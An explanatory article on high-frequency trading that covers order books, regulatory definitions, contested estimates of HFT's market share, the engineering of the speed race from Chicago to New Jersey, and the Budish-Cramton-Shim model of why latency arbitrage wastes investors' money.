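# High-frequency trading: how competition on speed creates market failures that people notice too late

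## What is high-frequency trading?

High-frequency trading (HFT) is a form of automated trading in which a firm's computers send and cancel many orders very quickly. The firm trades with its own money, makes a small amount on each trade, and usually ends the day holding little or nothing. Much of its profit depends on reacting to price changes before its rivals, and firms now compete over millionths of a second.

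High-frequency trading (HFT) emerged after electronic systems replaced trading floors and programs replaced many of the people who traded there. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, dates the decisive shift to the late 2000s, by which time HFT firms had taken over market making (standing ready to buy and sell) on most trading venues. Few outsiders paid attention until 6 May 2010, when the share prices of some of the largest American companies collapsed and recovered within minutes. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, describe HFT before that day as a "relatively esoteric and secretive cottage industry". Prices can move that far that fast because a share price is only the best offer still open at that moment.

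### The order book

A modern exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Traders add to it with limit orders, which give a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, such as "buy 300 shares at $10.00 or less". If nobody is selling at that price, the order waits in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. A market order gives only a quantity and trades immediately against the best offers on the other side, whatever their prices.

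Waiting orders queue by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose three traders have each offered to buy at $10.00. The earliest wants 100 shares, the next 300 and the latest 200. If a market order to sell 250 shares arrives, the earliest trader gets 100 shares, the next gets 150 and the latest gets none. Arriving a moment sooner can therefore be worth money even when there is no new information to trade on.

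If the best price for selling a share is $10.00 and the best price for buying one is $10.02, the two-cent difference is called the spread. Anyone who buys with a market order and immediately sells again loses two cents a share. A market maker keeps both buy and sell orders open to collect the spread.

In the classic models that Aldridge reviews, some of the people who trade with a market maker know more than the market maker does. If a market maker pays $10.00 for a share that the seller knows is worth $9.90, it loses ten cents, five times the two-cent spread. The spread has to cover such losses. When a market maker can't tell how likely they have become, it makes sense to widen the spread, offer to trade less, or leave the market.

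### What a large order pays

The table shows the buying side of an order book, with invented numbers, first when it is full and then after the market makers have cancelled most of their offers to buy.

| Price offered | Shares wanted, full book | Shares wanted, thin book |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 600 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 900 | 0 |
| $9.98 | 1,200 | 100 |
| $9.96 | 1,500 | 200 |
| $9.80 | 800 | 800 |
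| $9.00 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

An investor sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares into the full book. 600 shares sell at $10.00, 900 at $9.99 and the last 500 at $9.98. The proceeds are $6,000 + $8,991 + $4,990 = $19,981, an average of $9.9905 a share. The order uses up two price levels and part of a third, and the investor receives $19 less than if every share had sold at the best price.

In the thin book, buyers want only 400 shares at $9.96 or more, down from 4,200. The low offers to buy at $9.80 and $9.00 are still there, perhaps because private investors hoping for a bargain placed them days ago and aren't watching. The same order now sells 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.98, 200 at $9.96, 800 at $9.80 and 800 at $9.00. It raises $19,030, an average of $9.515 a share, and the last trade takes place 10 per cent below the first, even though there was no bad news about the company.

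Liquidity is the ability to trade a given quantity quickly without moving the price much. Here it depended almost entirely on who was willing to stay in the market. The best offer didn't reveal the difference, because it was $10.00 in both cases until the order arrived.

The investor could have guarded against this with a limit order to sell at $9.95 or better, but in the thin book that order would have sold only 400 shares and left 1,600 unsold. A trader has to choose between insisting on a price and trading immediately, and the choice is harder in a thin book.

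### Algorithmic trading, HFT and AI trading

Algorithmic trading is the broadest of these three terms, which people often use interchangeably. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines it as trading in which a computer algorithm decides individual features of an order, such as whether to send it, when, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. ESMA (2021), the EU's markets regulator, explains that this definition excludes software that only passes orders on to a venue or only alerts a human trader to an opportunity.

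Algorithmic trading does not require speed. Kirilenko and Lo suggest that the first algorithmic trading strategy may have been the portfolio theory Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The theory gives the ideal weight of each share in a portfolio, and subtracting the current weights from the ideal ones shows which trades to make.

A more everyday case is a pension fund that has decided to sell two million shares. A single market order would move the price against the fund, as happened with the thin book above, so the fund uses an execution program that splits the sale into small pieces and spreads them over the day, giving buyers time to refill the book. This is algorithmic trading but not HFT, because the fund decided to sell for its own reasons, ends the day with very different holdings, and doesn't need to be faster than other traders. Such programs are common. Coalition Greenwich, a research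 firm, reports that traders at funds and other investors run nearly 40 per cent of their trading flow through algorithms.

MiFID II defines high-frequency trading (HFT) as algorithmic trading with three features. First, the firm uses equipment meant to cut latency, the time between an event and the arrival of the firm's response at the exchange. For example, it may rent space for its computers in the exchange's own data centre, which is called co-location. Second, the firm's system handles individual orders without a human. Third, the firm sends many messages (orders, quotes or cancellations), averaging at least two per second in one instrument or four per second across all instruments on a venue. Only messages about liquid instruments, sent when the firm trades for its own account, count towards these thresholds.

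Two messages a second is a low threshold for an industry whose reaction times are measured in microseconds. Over an eight-hour day, it amounts to 57,600 messages in a single share, far more than any person could send, but it measures message volume directly and speed only indirectly. Many of the firms and venues that ESMA consulted thought the test caught too many firms, and a couple wanted higher thresholds or a direct measure of latency. Their proposals contradicted one another, and ESMA did not change the definition.

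AI trading can fall into either category, because it can be slow or fast. It is best understood as trading by a program whose behaviour comes from training, on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules people wrote by hand. MiFID II has no separate category for it, and Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that the law does not specifically address AI. ESMA's February 2026 guidance to national supervisors treated AI as an emerging development within algorithmic trading.

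Most HFT has used hand-written rules with fitted parameters. A programmer might write "if the index future rises by more than x, cancel our offers to sell", and then set x using a statistical analysis of past data. Fitting x is a little like learning, but the program can't create new rules.

Even expert testimony can confuse algorithmic trading with AI-driven trading. *Written evidence submitted by Dr. Daniele D'Alvia and Prof. Rosa Lastra* to the UK Parliament cites the 2010 crash as an early example of what "AI-powered" algorithms can do, although most of the programs involved followed fixed rules. According to FIN (2025), UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, argued to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the two are different and that people should not conflate them.

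### What HFT firms do

In market making, a program offers to buy at $10.00 and to sell at $10.02. When the price of a related instrument moves, it cancels both offers and posts new ones, perhaps at $10.01 and $10.03. It may do this thousands of times for every trade it completes, which is why HFT produces so many more orders than trades. In European derivatives markets at the end of 2019, trading without algorithms made up about 70 per cent of trades, but most orders came from algorithmic firms, particularly HFT firms. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020) attributes the gap to market makers constantly posting quotes, most of which never lead to a trade.

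Most market makers of this kind are not banks. FIA EPTA (2021), the trade association for European firms that trade on their own account, stresses that its members are independent investment firms. They answer to their owners and follow their own risk limits, and the basic mechanics of the order book allow them to cancel their orders.

Arbitrage between related instruments relies on prices that should move together. A future on a share index and a fund that holds the same shares are two ways of buying nearly the same thing. Suppose the future jumps by 0.1 per cent. For an instant, offers to sell the fund still stand at the old price. A program buys the fund, sells the future, and keeps the difference once the two prices line up again. Aldridge, following work by the economist Eric Budish and colleagues, points out that price relationships that seem stable over minutes break down over microseconds,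 so these opportunities recur all day. The practice is called latency arbitrage when the profit comes from trading against offers that their owners have not had time to update.

Other HFT programs trade on very short-term signals. If buyers in the order book want 4,200 shares close to the current price and sellers are offering only 500, the price's next move is somewhat more likely to be up. A program can buy now and sell seconds later. Each prediction may be barely better than a coin toss, and the method is profitable only because the program repeats it at very low cost.

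In practice these activities overlap. A market maker needs short-term signals to decide when to cancel its orders, and a signal that leads it to withdraw an offer to sell may also lead it to buy from slower traders. A firm can therefore switch from supplying liquidity to taking it without changing its program.

### How much of the market is HFT?

Estimates of HFT's share of trading differ by a factor of two or more, largely because they define HFT differently. ESMA's *High-frequency trading activity in the EU* (2014) applied two definitions to the same trades, in 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. Firms whose main business was HFT accounted for 24 per cent of the value traded. Identifying HFT by how long each firm's orders in a given stock stayed in the order book gave 43 per cent. Most of the difference comes from banks, which are not HFT firms but do some trading that looks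 just like HFT. They made up 22 of the 43 percentage points.

The choice of unit matters as much as the definition. Under the same two definitions, HFT made up 30 or 49 per cent of trades by number, and 58 or 76 per cent of orders. An accurate report could therefore put HFT's share for the same month as low as 24 per cent or as high as 76 per cent.

The best recent European figure comes from ESMA's later survey, which used 2018 and 2019 data from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. HFT accounted for around 60 per cent of the volume traded in shares. This does not show that HFT had grown from 24 or 43 per cent, because the definition and the sample had both changed.

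The 60 per cent also applies only to trading on those venues. ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) shows that continuous trading in public order books, where HFT firms compete on speed, made up only about 45 per cent of turnover in European shares in 2025, down from about 54 per cent in 2022. The rest went through closing auctions, dealers trading directly with clients, and other channels. If HFT firms did 60 per cent of the continuous trading and none of the rest, their share of all turnover would be about 27 per cent. This is an illustration, not an estimate, of how much their share depends on which trading is counted.

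The most recent figure for the United States comes from a broker, Liquidnet. In *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, O'Connor (2025) attributes close to 45 per cent of total share volume to non-bank market makers and HFT firms together. He does not explain how he counted, so the figure is best read as a rough industry estimate. The category is also wider than HFT, because it presumably includes firms that fill small investors' orders away from the exchanges. Off-exchange trading as a whole made up 50.6 per cent of American volume in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026).

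Another figure often repeated in writing about AI and finance is that algorithms carry out 60 to 70 per cent of trades. The London School of Economics article *AI and the stock market* (2025) attributes it to unnamed "estimates" and gives no country, year or type of asset. Similar figures for HFT alone circulated much earlier. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* mentions an estimate by the consultancy TABB Group that HFT made up 61 per cent of American shares traded in 2009 and 51 per cent later, as well as a newspaper's claim of 70 per cent of trades. The source of the "60 to 70" figure is unknown. It may come from these older HFT figures, with "HFT" later replaced by "algorithmic", but the resemblance doesn't prove it.

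Whatever its origin, the number can't be right for markets in general. On the European share venues that ESMA surveyed, HFT alone made up about 60 per cent, so all algorithmic trading must have made up more. In derivatives, algorithms accounted for only about 30 per cent of trades at the end of 2019. In bonds, algorithmic trading other than HFT rose from almost nothing to a peak of about 80 per cent during 2019.

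## How fast is trading now, and how do firms save time?

The fastest trading firms react to a price change in less than 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), during which light travels less than 30 metres. The programs that do this mostly follow simple, fixed rules.

Firms keep their speeds secret, so most of the evidence comes from exchanges and interviews. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has asked people in the industry about speed since 2011, and his research project relies mainly on interviews, according to the University of Edinburgh's *A Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading*. *Just how fast?* (MacKenzie, 2019) gives the shortest time between the arrival of a price signal and a firm's response as five microseconds in 2011. In September 2018 Eurex, Europe's leading futures exchange, released data showing a time of 84 nanoseconds, about 60 times faster.

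| Unit | How far light travels | An example from trading |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 300,000 km | Requests reached Deutsche Börse's trading system at a peak rate of 201,000 a second in June 2025 |
| Millisecond (a thousandth) | 300 km | News of a price change in Chicago took more than 7 milliseconds to reach New Jersey in early 2010, and just under 4 by 2016 |
| Microsecond (a millionth) | 300 m | A fast firm took 5 microseconds to react in 2011 |
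| Nanosecond (a billionth) | 30 cm | A fast firm took 84 nanoseconds in 2018 |

The peak rate comes from *T7 Latency Performance Updates* (2025), a presentation by Deutsche Börse, the German group that owns Eurex. The other figures show the time saved at different points along a signal's path. The route from Chicago to New Jersey is the best documented.

### The distance from Chicago to New Jersey

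The signal starts in Aurora, outside Chicago, at the matching engine of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A matching engine is the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, and this one handles the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index. The signal ends in Carteret, New Jersey, where Nasdaq's matching engine handles SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The future's price usually moves first, so a firm that learns of the move early can trade against SPY quotes that don't yet reflect it.

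In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013) compared the two markets' time stamps over 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012. They attributed 20 per cent of trading in SPY to direct reactions to changes in the future's price.

The two matching engines are 1,179 km apart. Light travels at about 299,800 km a second in a vacuum and at about two thirds of that speed, 199,900 km a second, in glass. The shortest possible one-way times are therefore:

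- through air: 1,179 ÷ 299,800 = 0.00393 seconds, or 3.93 milliseconds
- through glass fibre: 1,179 ÷ 199,900 = 0.00590 seconds, or 5.90 milliseconds

Air slows light so little that it adds only about a microsecond to the time in a vacuum.

Real cables are slower because they don't run straight. In April 2010 the fastest route took between 7.25 and 7.95 milliseconds, long enough for light to pass through at least 1,450 km of glass. That August Spread Networks opened a straighter cable, which cut the time to about 6.65 milliseconds. The cable cost about $300 million, according to press reports that Laughlin and colleagues cite.

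After that, firms could gain little more from cable. A perfectly straight cable would have saved at most another 0.75 milliseconds, while a radio signal along the same line could save 2.7 milliseconds.

### From fibre to microwave

A microwave link is a chain of dishes on towers, each passing the signal to the next. The dishes need a clear line of sight, so the curve of the Earth limits each hop to about 70 km over flat land. Even a well-planned route from Chicago to New Jersey needs 20 hops or more.

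A microwave network's delay depends heavily on the equipment on each tower. Manufacturers had designed most microwave radios for reliability and capacity, and the models on sale in 2010 could add anything from tens to thousands of microseconds per hop. Twenty radios that each added 100 microseconds would add 2 milliseconds in total, eliminating most of the advantage over cable. At 10 microseconds each, they would add only 0.2 milliseconds.

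Laughlin and colleagues calculated that a route could stray about 70 km from the straight line and still be only 10 km longer, which adds 33 microseconds.

Rain can interrupt microwave links, and they carry far less data than fibre. The low capacity is not much of a problem, because traders mainly need to know whether a price has gone up or down. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that the trades they linked to the futures contract needed only about one bit of information per second, roughly what Edison's stock ticker carried.

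By September 2012, companies held or had applied for licences for at least 15 microwave networks on the route, with estimated times of 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds. The best link had reached 3.98 milliseconds by 2016, according to figures from MacKenzie's book *Trading at the Speed of Light* cited in a Cato Institute review. The review also lists 5.79 milliseconds as a time achieved over fibre, but this is more likely the theoretical minimum for a straight cable made of slightly faster glass.

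At 3.98 milliseconds, there was almost no time left to save on the long-distance part of the route. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, a paper by Budish, Cramton and Shim, recalls one observer's joke, made when the Spread Networks cable was new, that the next step would be a tunnel to avoid the planet's "pesky curvature". Laughlin and colleagues calculated that sending a signal straight through the Earth would save about three microseconds.

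Their data also showed that, from around the start of 2012, some trades in New Jersey followed Chicago price changes by less than 3.93 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel between the two markets. Either programs were predicting the price changes from the state of the Chicago order book, or firms were using synchronised clocks to send orders to both markets at once, but the data could not show which.

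### The last few hundred metres

MacKenzie counted 17 competing microwave links built since 2010 between the CME's data centre and those in New Jersey. By 2019 only three firms were still competing. Their long-distance times were so close that they began trying to save time at the ends of the route.

The CME had not let the three firms put dishes on the roof of its data centre, so the signal had to travel through several hundred metres of cable to the nearest towers, which added perhaps as much as a microsecond. In 2017 Bloomberg revealed that a company affiliated with Jump Trading, a leading HFT firm, had paid $14 million for a field across the road and put antennas there. The other two firms then built their own antennas close by, since the firm whose order arrives first usually makes the profit. Within about two years the owner of the data centre had put up a tower on its grounds, at least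 30 metres closer than any of the firms' antennas. MacKenzie heard that all firms using the tower would get cables of the same length, regardless of where on it their dishes were mounted.

The same three firms were competing between London and Frankfurt, where the obstacle is the English Channel. In 2016, two microwave companies owned by HFT firms applied to build 300-metre masts on the Kent coast, as tall as the Eiffel Tower, to send the signal across by the shortest path. The local council refused, so the links had to cross further south, which added about ten microseconds of delay.

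Microwave links can't cross an ocean. In 2019 the most important signals from America to Europe still went by undersea cable, though firms were almost certainly testing shortwave radio, which can travel thousands of kilometres by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. Shortwave is unreliable and has very little capacity. Two engineers who had built fast microwave links told MacKenzie that a network of a hundred or more satellites was also feasible, and possibly within the industry's budget.

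### Inside the data centre

A fast link from Chicago helps little if the firm's computer is far from the exchange's. With 100 km of fibre between them, each message would take half a millisecond. Co-location removes nearly all of that delay. Deutsche Börse's *25 Years of IPO* dates co-location on the group's markets to around 2006, when banks and brokers began placing their trading programs in the exchange's data centre or as close to it as they could.

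Once everyone is in the same building, the position of a firm's rack can affect its speed. Twenty extra metres of cable add 100 nanoseconds, more than the reaction time that Eurex published in 2018. Exchanges therefore give all customers almost the same length of cable, even those with racks next to the matching engine. At Deutsche Börse, the longest and shortest connections differ by no more than 35 centimetres, or 1.75 nanoseconds, according to the group's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). It planned to narrow the gap further in 2026.

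Firms also save time by choosing a faster source of prices. Each American stock exchange sells a direct feed of its own order book. It also sends its best prices and its trades to a consolidated feed, which merges the data from all exchanges and publishes a single best price for the whole market. The consolidated feed is slower because the data has to travel to another site and be merged before it reaches traders. The exchanges' data centres in and around New Jersey are up to 50 km apart, and a signal takes at least 250 microseconds to travel that far by fibre. HFT firms buy the direct feeds and work out the best price themselves.

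American rules allow an exchange's direct feed to arrive before the consolidated feed, but the exchange must not send data to the direct feed first. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange paid $5 million to settle allegations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, that it had sent data to two direct feeds early for a period between 2008 and 2010. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Pays SEC $5 Million Settlement Over Datafeed Timings* traces the head start to a software issue and to an internal path that was shorter for one direct feed than for the consolidated feed.

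### Replying before the message has arrived

In an ordinary computer, an incoming price passes through the network card and the operating system before it reaches the trading program, and the order goes back the same way. The fastest firms skip these steps with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a single task. The chip receives the price and sends the order without any ordinary software. Deutsche Börse recommends such chips to customers that want to connect directly to its network.

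On Eurex, the price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bit of a market update, so even a chip with no delay of its own would have to wait to read them. The fastest firms save this time by starting to send an order when the first bit arrives, before they can tell whether they want to trade. The chip reads the rest of the update while the front of the order is already on the cable. If the update gives no reason to trade, the chip changes the order's destination to a special address, and the exchange's equipment discards the order.

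Deutsche Börse calls this speculative triggering. It works because the first switch an order reaches (a device that directs network traffic) begins forwarding a message before all of it has arrived, so the first few bytes are enough to reserve a place in the queue. At first, firms sent large numbers of unwanted orders just to hold a place, which put a heavy load on the trading system. Eurex introduced the special address in July 2020 to keep these orders out.

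In February 2025, Deutsche Börse measured the time between a market update leaving its system and a firm's reply coming back. The exchange's own equipment accounted for at least 2,787 nanoseconds. In the most active products, around ten firms replied in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so their computers and chips added less than 43 nanoseconds. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 84 nanoseconds from 2018, because the exchange has since changed its equipment.

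### The exchange's queue

The order then has to wait in a queue. When a price moves, many firms respond at the same moment, and Deutsche Börse's network can deliver messages much faster than its matching engine can process them. In one burst on Eurex in February 2025, the network delivered messages at about 8,000 per millisecond, while the matching engine processed about 300. At 300 per millisecond, each message takes about 3.3 microseconds, and the hundredth in line waits about a third of a millisecond.

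A firm that arrives a few nanoseconds late can end up hundreds of microseconds behind. The delay is also a risk for market makers, because their cancellations wait in the same queue as orders from firms racing to trade against their stale quotes.

### The dispute over three nanoseconds

Since 2025 the French trading firm Mosaic Finance has been in a public dispute with Eurex over an extreme form of speculative triggering. Mosaic claims that some competitors send millions of incomplete messages a second, so that the start of an order is already on its way when a real price update arrives. Mosaic estimates that this saves about 3.2 nanoseconds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths*. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* cites laboratory tests by Mosaic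 that suggested a saving of up to 6.4 nanoseconds.

A gain that small could matter, because when Deutsche Börse examined bursts of messages passing through one of its switches, any message that arrived more than three nanoseconds before another stayed ahead of it. But only Mosaic claims that rivals have made hundreds of millions from the trick, and Eurex calls the allegations baseless. A court in Wiesbaden rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without ruling on the substance.

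In December 2025, Eurex (2025) announced that it would count non-standard signal patterns towards its message limits from 20 April 2026. A firm may send at most 30,000 messages a second and 600,000 a minute over one connection, but these limits had covered only complete messages. Eurex confirmed that it allowed customers to send the patterns to cut latency and that it had set no limit on them. Market participants told Global Trading that the change would end the practice, which seems likely if sending the patterns really requires millions of messages a second. Eurex denied that the change was a ban.

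The American exchange group Cboe has taken a harder line. In *Prohibited Messaging Activity* (2025), it told firms that deliberately sending incomplete or corrupted data broke its rules. In January 2026 Cboe proposed including this ban in a wider rule on disruptive trading, and in March the SEC (2026) suspended the proposal while it considered whether to approve it. According to the National Law Review's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback*, two trade associations had objected that the rule was unclear and would let Cboe treat recklessness as proof of intent. The SEC had until August 2026 to approve or reject the proposal, unless it reopened the consultation. Cboe says its existing rules already forbid nearly everything in the proposal.

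## Why does the race for speed not end by itself?

Firms keep spending on speed because the profit from a price change goes to whoever reacts first, however fast the others have become. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim modeled this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2015), using trading programs that follow fixed rules. They blame the way exchanges process orders and think the character of the firms matters little.

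### A race between equals

The model has one security and a public signal that always equals the security's value. The security could be SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the signal the price of the future on the same index. Several trading firms see the signal at the same instant and have equally fast equipment. One of them acts as market maker, offering to buy just below the value and sell just above it. Investors arrive at random times to buy or sell one share each, for reasons unrelated to the signal.

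Now suppose the signal jumps up. This makes the market maker's offer to sell too cheap (a stale quote), so the market maker sends a message to cancel it. At the same instant, every other firm sends an order to buy at the old price. Budish and his co-authors call this sniping, and it is the simplest form of latency arbitrage.

The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive matters. If N firms, including the market maker, are equally fast, each has a 1/N chance of being first. The market maker therefore loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 80% with five firms and 90% with ten.

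This market maker learns exactly what its rivals learn, at the same moment, unlike the market maker in the classic models. It usually loses the race because it sends one message and its rivals send N − 1. Faster equipment doesn't help for long, because its rivals buy it too.

### What the race adds to the spread

The market maker has to recover these losses from investors. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, a conference talk, gives two conditions that hold once firms have settled on their best strategies:

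λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

λ_invest × s/2 = N × c_speed

The symbols mean:

- λ_invest: the average number of investors who arrive per minute
- s: the spread, so that each investor pays half of it, s/2, on top of the true value
- λ_jump: the average number of jumps in the value per minute
- J: the size of a jump, up or down
- Pr(J > s/2): the probability that a jump is big enough to make sniping profitable
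- E(J − s/2 | J > s/2): the average profit from sniping one share after such a jump
- N: the number of fast firms
- c_speed: what each firm pays for speed per minute

The left side of both lines is the total that investors pay per minute. In the first line, it equals the whole profit available from stale quotes, because the spread must cover two amounts. The market maker loses (N − 1)/N of that profit to snipers, since it sometimes cancels in time. It also gives up the 1/N that it could win as a sniper. If the spread didn't cover both amounts, the firm would do better to stop quoting and start sniping. The two fractions add up to one, so N drops out.

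The second line comes from free entry. If firms win more than they spend on speed, another firm joins, and this continues until their winnings equal their spending.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 20 investors trade each minute and the value jumps four times a minute, by 1.5 cents each time. If h is half the spread in cents, the first condition is:

20h = 4(1.5 − h)

This gives 24h = 6, so h is 0.25 cents. Investors pay 20 × 0.25 = 5 cents a minute, and stale quotes are worth 4 × 1.25 = 5 cents a minute. If speed costs each firm 1 cent a minute, those 5 cents cover the speed costs of five firms.

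The market maker collects 5 cents from investors, loses 1 cent to each of the four snipers, and spends the remaining cent on speed. Each sniper also spends its cent on speed. All five firms break even, and the investors' 5 cents are all spent on cables, chips and engineers.

Without sniping, the spread in this model would be zero, because the market maker has no other costs. Real spreads also have to cover losses to better-informed traders and the risk of holding shares. The 2013 draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* claims that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than before electronic trading.

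Sniping also makes the order book thinner. If a market maker offers two shares at the same price, snipers take both when the quote goes stale, but only some investors want two. If five of the 20 investors do, the second share earns 5h a minute and still loses 4(1.5 − h), so it needs a half-spread of about 0.67 cents, compared with 0.25 for the first. Large orders therefore cost more per share, even though nobody in the model has private information.

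### Why extra speed changes nothing for investors

If all five firms become twice as fast, each still wins one race in five, and investors and jumps arrive as often as before. Speed does not appear in the first condition, so the half-spread stays at 0.25 cents and investors still pay 5 cents a minute.

Faster equipment will probably cost more. If it costs 1.25 cents a minute, the same prize supports only four firms, but investors still pay the same total. Something like this may have happened between Chicago and New Jersey, where only three firms were left in the microwave race by 2019.

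### Why no firm can stop alone

The firms would be better off if they all stopped buying speed. They would still race, but more slowly, and each would save the cent a minute it now spends on speed. The table shows each firm's earnings in cents a minute, after paying for speed, if the half-spread stayed at 0.25 cents.

| How many of the five firms pay for speed | Profit of a firm that pays | Profit of a firm that doesn't |
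|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| One | 4 | 0 |
| Four | 0.25 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | – |

When no firm pays for speed, any one of them can raise its profit from 1 cent to 4 cents by buying it, because that firm will then win every race. The others earn nothing until they buy it too, and once every firm has, they all make zero profit. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by breaking an agreement, although all would do better if everyone kept it. Firms also keep their speeds secret, so it would be hard to check whether any of them had broken an agreement not to buy speed.

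A firm that drops out alone gains nothing either, because it saves 1 cent but loses the 1 cent it was winning. The other four firms now make a small profit, which gives a new firm a reason to take its place.

A market maker could stay in business with slow equipment, but snipers would hit its stale quote at every price jump. Its 5 cents of losses would use up the 5 cents it collected from investors. It therefore couldn't afford a narrower spread than its fast rivals, and investors would save nothing by dealing only with slow market makers. A truce among the fast firms wouldn't save investors money either, because slower snipers would still hit stale quotes.

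Aldridge still described the race as a prisoner's dilemma in 2026, and other researchers have found the same pattern outside stock markets. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025), which draws its evidence from blockchains, models a race in which rivals cancel out each trader's gain from being slightly faster by speeding up too, and traders spend most of the value of being first on speed. Total spending in the model falls if traders can bid for first place in an auction, because the losers have less reason to keep racing. This supports Budish, Cramton and Shim's view that the waste comes from the rule for deciding who goes first.

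### The evidence from futures and funds

The main evidence in the paper is a comparison of the E-mini future in Chicago with SPY in New York from 2005 to 2011. Over a day, an hour or even a minute, the two prices move almost exactly together, but over very short intervals the relationship almost disappears. In 2011 the median correlation between their price changes was roughly 0.1 over ten milliseconds and less than 0.01 over one millisecond, where 1 means they moved in step and 0 means they were unrelated.

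Some of this is unavoidable, since light needs about four milliseconds to get from one market to the other. But the correlation stayed close to zero even when the researchers adjusted the clocks for the travel time. This isn't surprising, because each security has its own order book and nothing makes the two books change at once.

A trader can make money from the gap between the futures price and the price of SPY. On 9 August 2011, for example, the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points, or 0.2 per cent, while the price of SPY did not change. About 89 per cent of such opportunities began with a move in the futures price.

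*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* shows that competition shortened trading opportunities without reducing the profit from each one, as it should have if this were an ordinary inefficiency. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, with no sign that competition was reducing it. The paper's model predicts this result because the total profit available depends on how often prices jump and by how much.

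The 2013 draft reports about a thousand opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year in total. At that rate, this one pair of securities would have taken four years to repay the cost of the Spread Networks cable, and microwave links overtook the cable within about two. But there are hundreds of similar pairs, such as gold futures and gold funds, and the same share often trades on several exchanges. Budish and his co-authors thought the combined total was in the billions, but were reluctant to give a precise figure.

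These data show that the opportunities existed, but not how many firms tried to take each one. Identifying a race also requires the messages that arrived too late, which exchanges don't normally publish. Researchers who obtained such messages from the London Stock Exchange found about one race a minute in each of the largest British shares. Nobody has done the same for the Chicago futures. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats races as the leading explanation for Chicago trades that occur a few microseconds apart, but the public data can't rule out that firms were reacting to the previous trade or that the exchange was releasing orders in bunches.

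### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, a sniper takes no risk, because the signal is always right and the sniper can sell at the new value at no cost. In practice, the futures price sometimes moves and then moves back, and a firm may not complete both halves of the trade. Firms that dislike risk may therefore leave some stale quotes alone. *To snipe or not to snipe, that is the question!* (2019) finds two thresholds of risk aversion in a similar model. Firms always snipe below the first, sometimes snipe between the two, and never snipe above the second.

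The same paper finds that all the firms gain if they informally cooperate by sniping less often. This is a more serious problem for the prisoner's dilemma explanation, because only a few firms compete on some routes and the same firms meet thousands of times a day, so in principle they could learn to cooperate. The frequency of races in London suggests that firms there had not done so by 2015, when the exchange recorded the messages.

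Free entry is also doubtful when a competitor needs its own towers and land next to the exchange, but this affects the second condition, not the first. If new firms can't enter, the existing ones keep part of the prize as profit and spend less of it on engineers, while investors pay the same amount.

*Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2017) finds that a faster exchange can either narrow or widen the bid-ask spread. It lets a market maker update its quotes sooner, which narrows the spread, but it also raises the chance that those quotes meet a sniper rather than an ordinary investor, which widens it. The net effect depends on how often news arrives relative to how often investors do. So it is safer to say that investors gain nothing when all the *firms* get faster than to say that speed never matters.

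Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, disputes where the arbitrage opportunities come from. Budish, Cramton and Shim take price jumps as given, but Kuhle points out that somebody's order must have moved the price. In his model, a large investor splits a purchase between two exchanges, and one half arrives first. A fast firm sees it, buys on the other exchange, and sells to the investor at a higher price when the second half arrives. He calculates that an investor in Albany, New York, who sent orders to Chicago and New York City at the same moment would be exposed to this 96 per cent of the time. He proposes letting investors specify when each exchange should execute their order. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, more than 99 per cent of the paired orders would execute together.

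This explains some opportunities well, but probably not most. Kuhle uses delays measured over the public internet, while large investors usually trade through brokers, whose computers can be much closer to the exchange. A timed order also doesn't help a market maker whose quote goes stale because of a central bank announcement, or because someone bought the future without ever wanting the fund.

The model also assumes that the signal already gives the right price, so it leaves out any benefit from speed. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* drops this assumption. Its snipers watch the flow of orders until they have learned enough about a security's value. Some of those orders come from investors with information of their own, so part of the snipers' profit may come at the expense of people who did research. However, *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites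 evidence that fast traders help prices reach their correct level and trade against temporary errors. If so, some of the spending on speed is useful, although this wouldn't show that firms spend the right amount.

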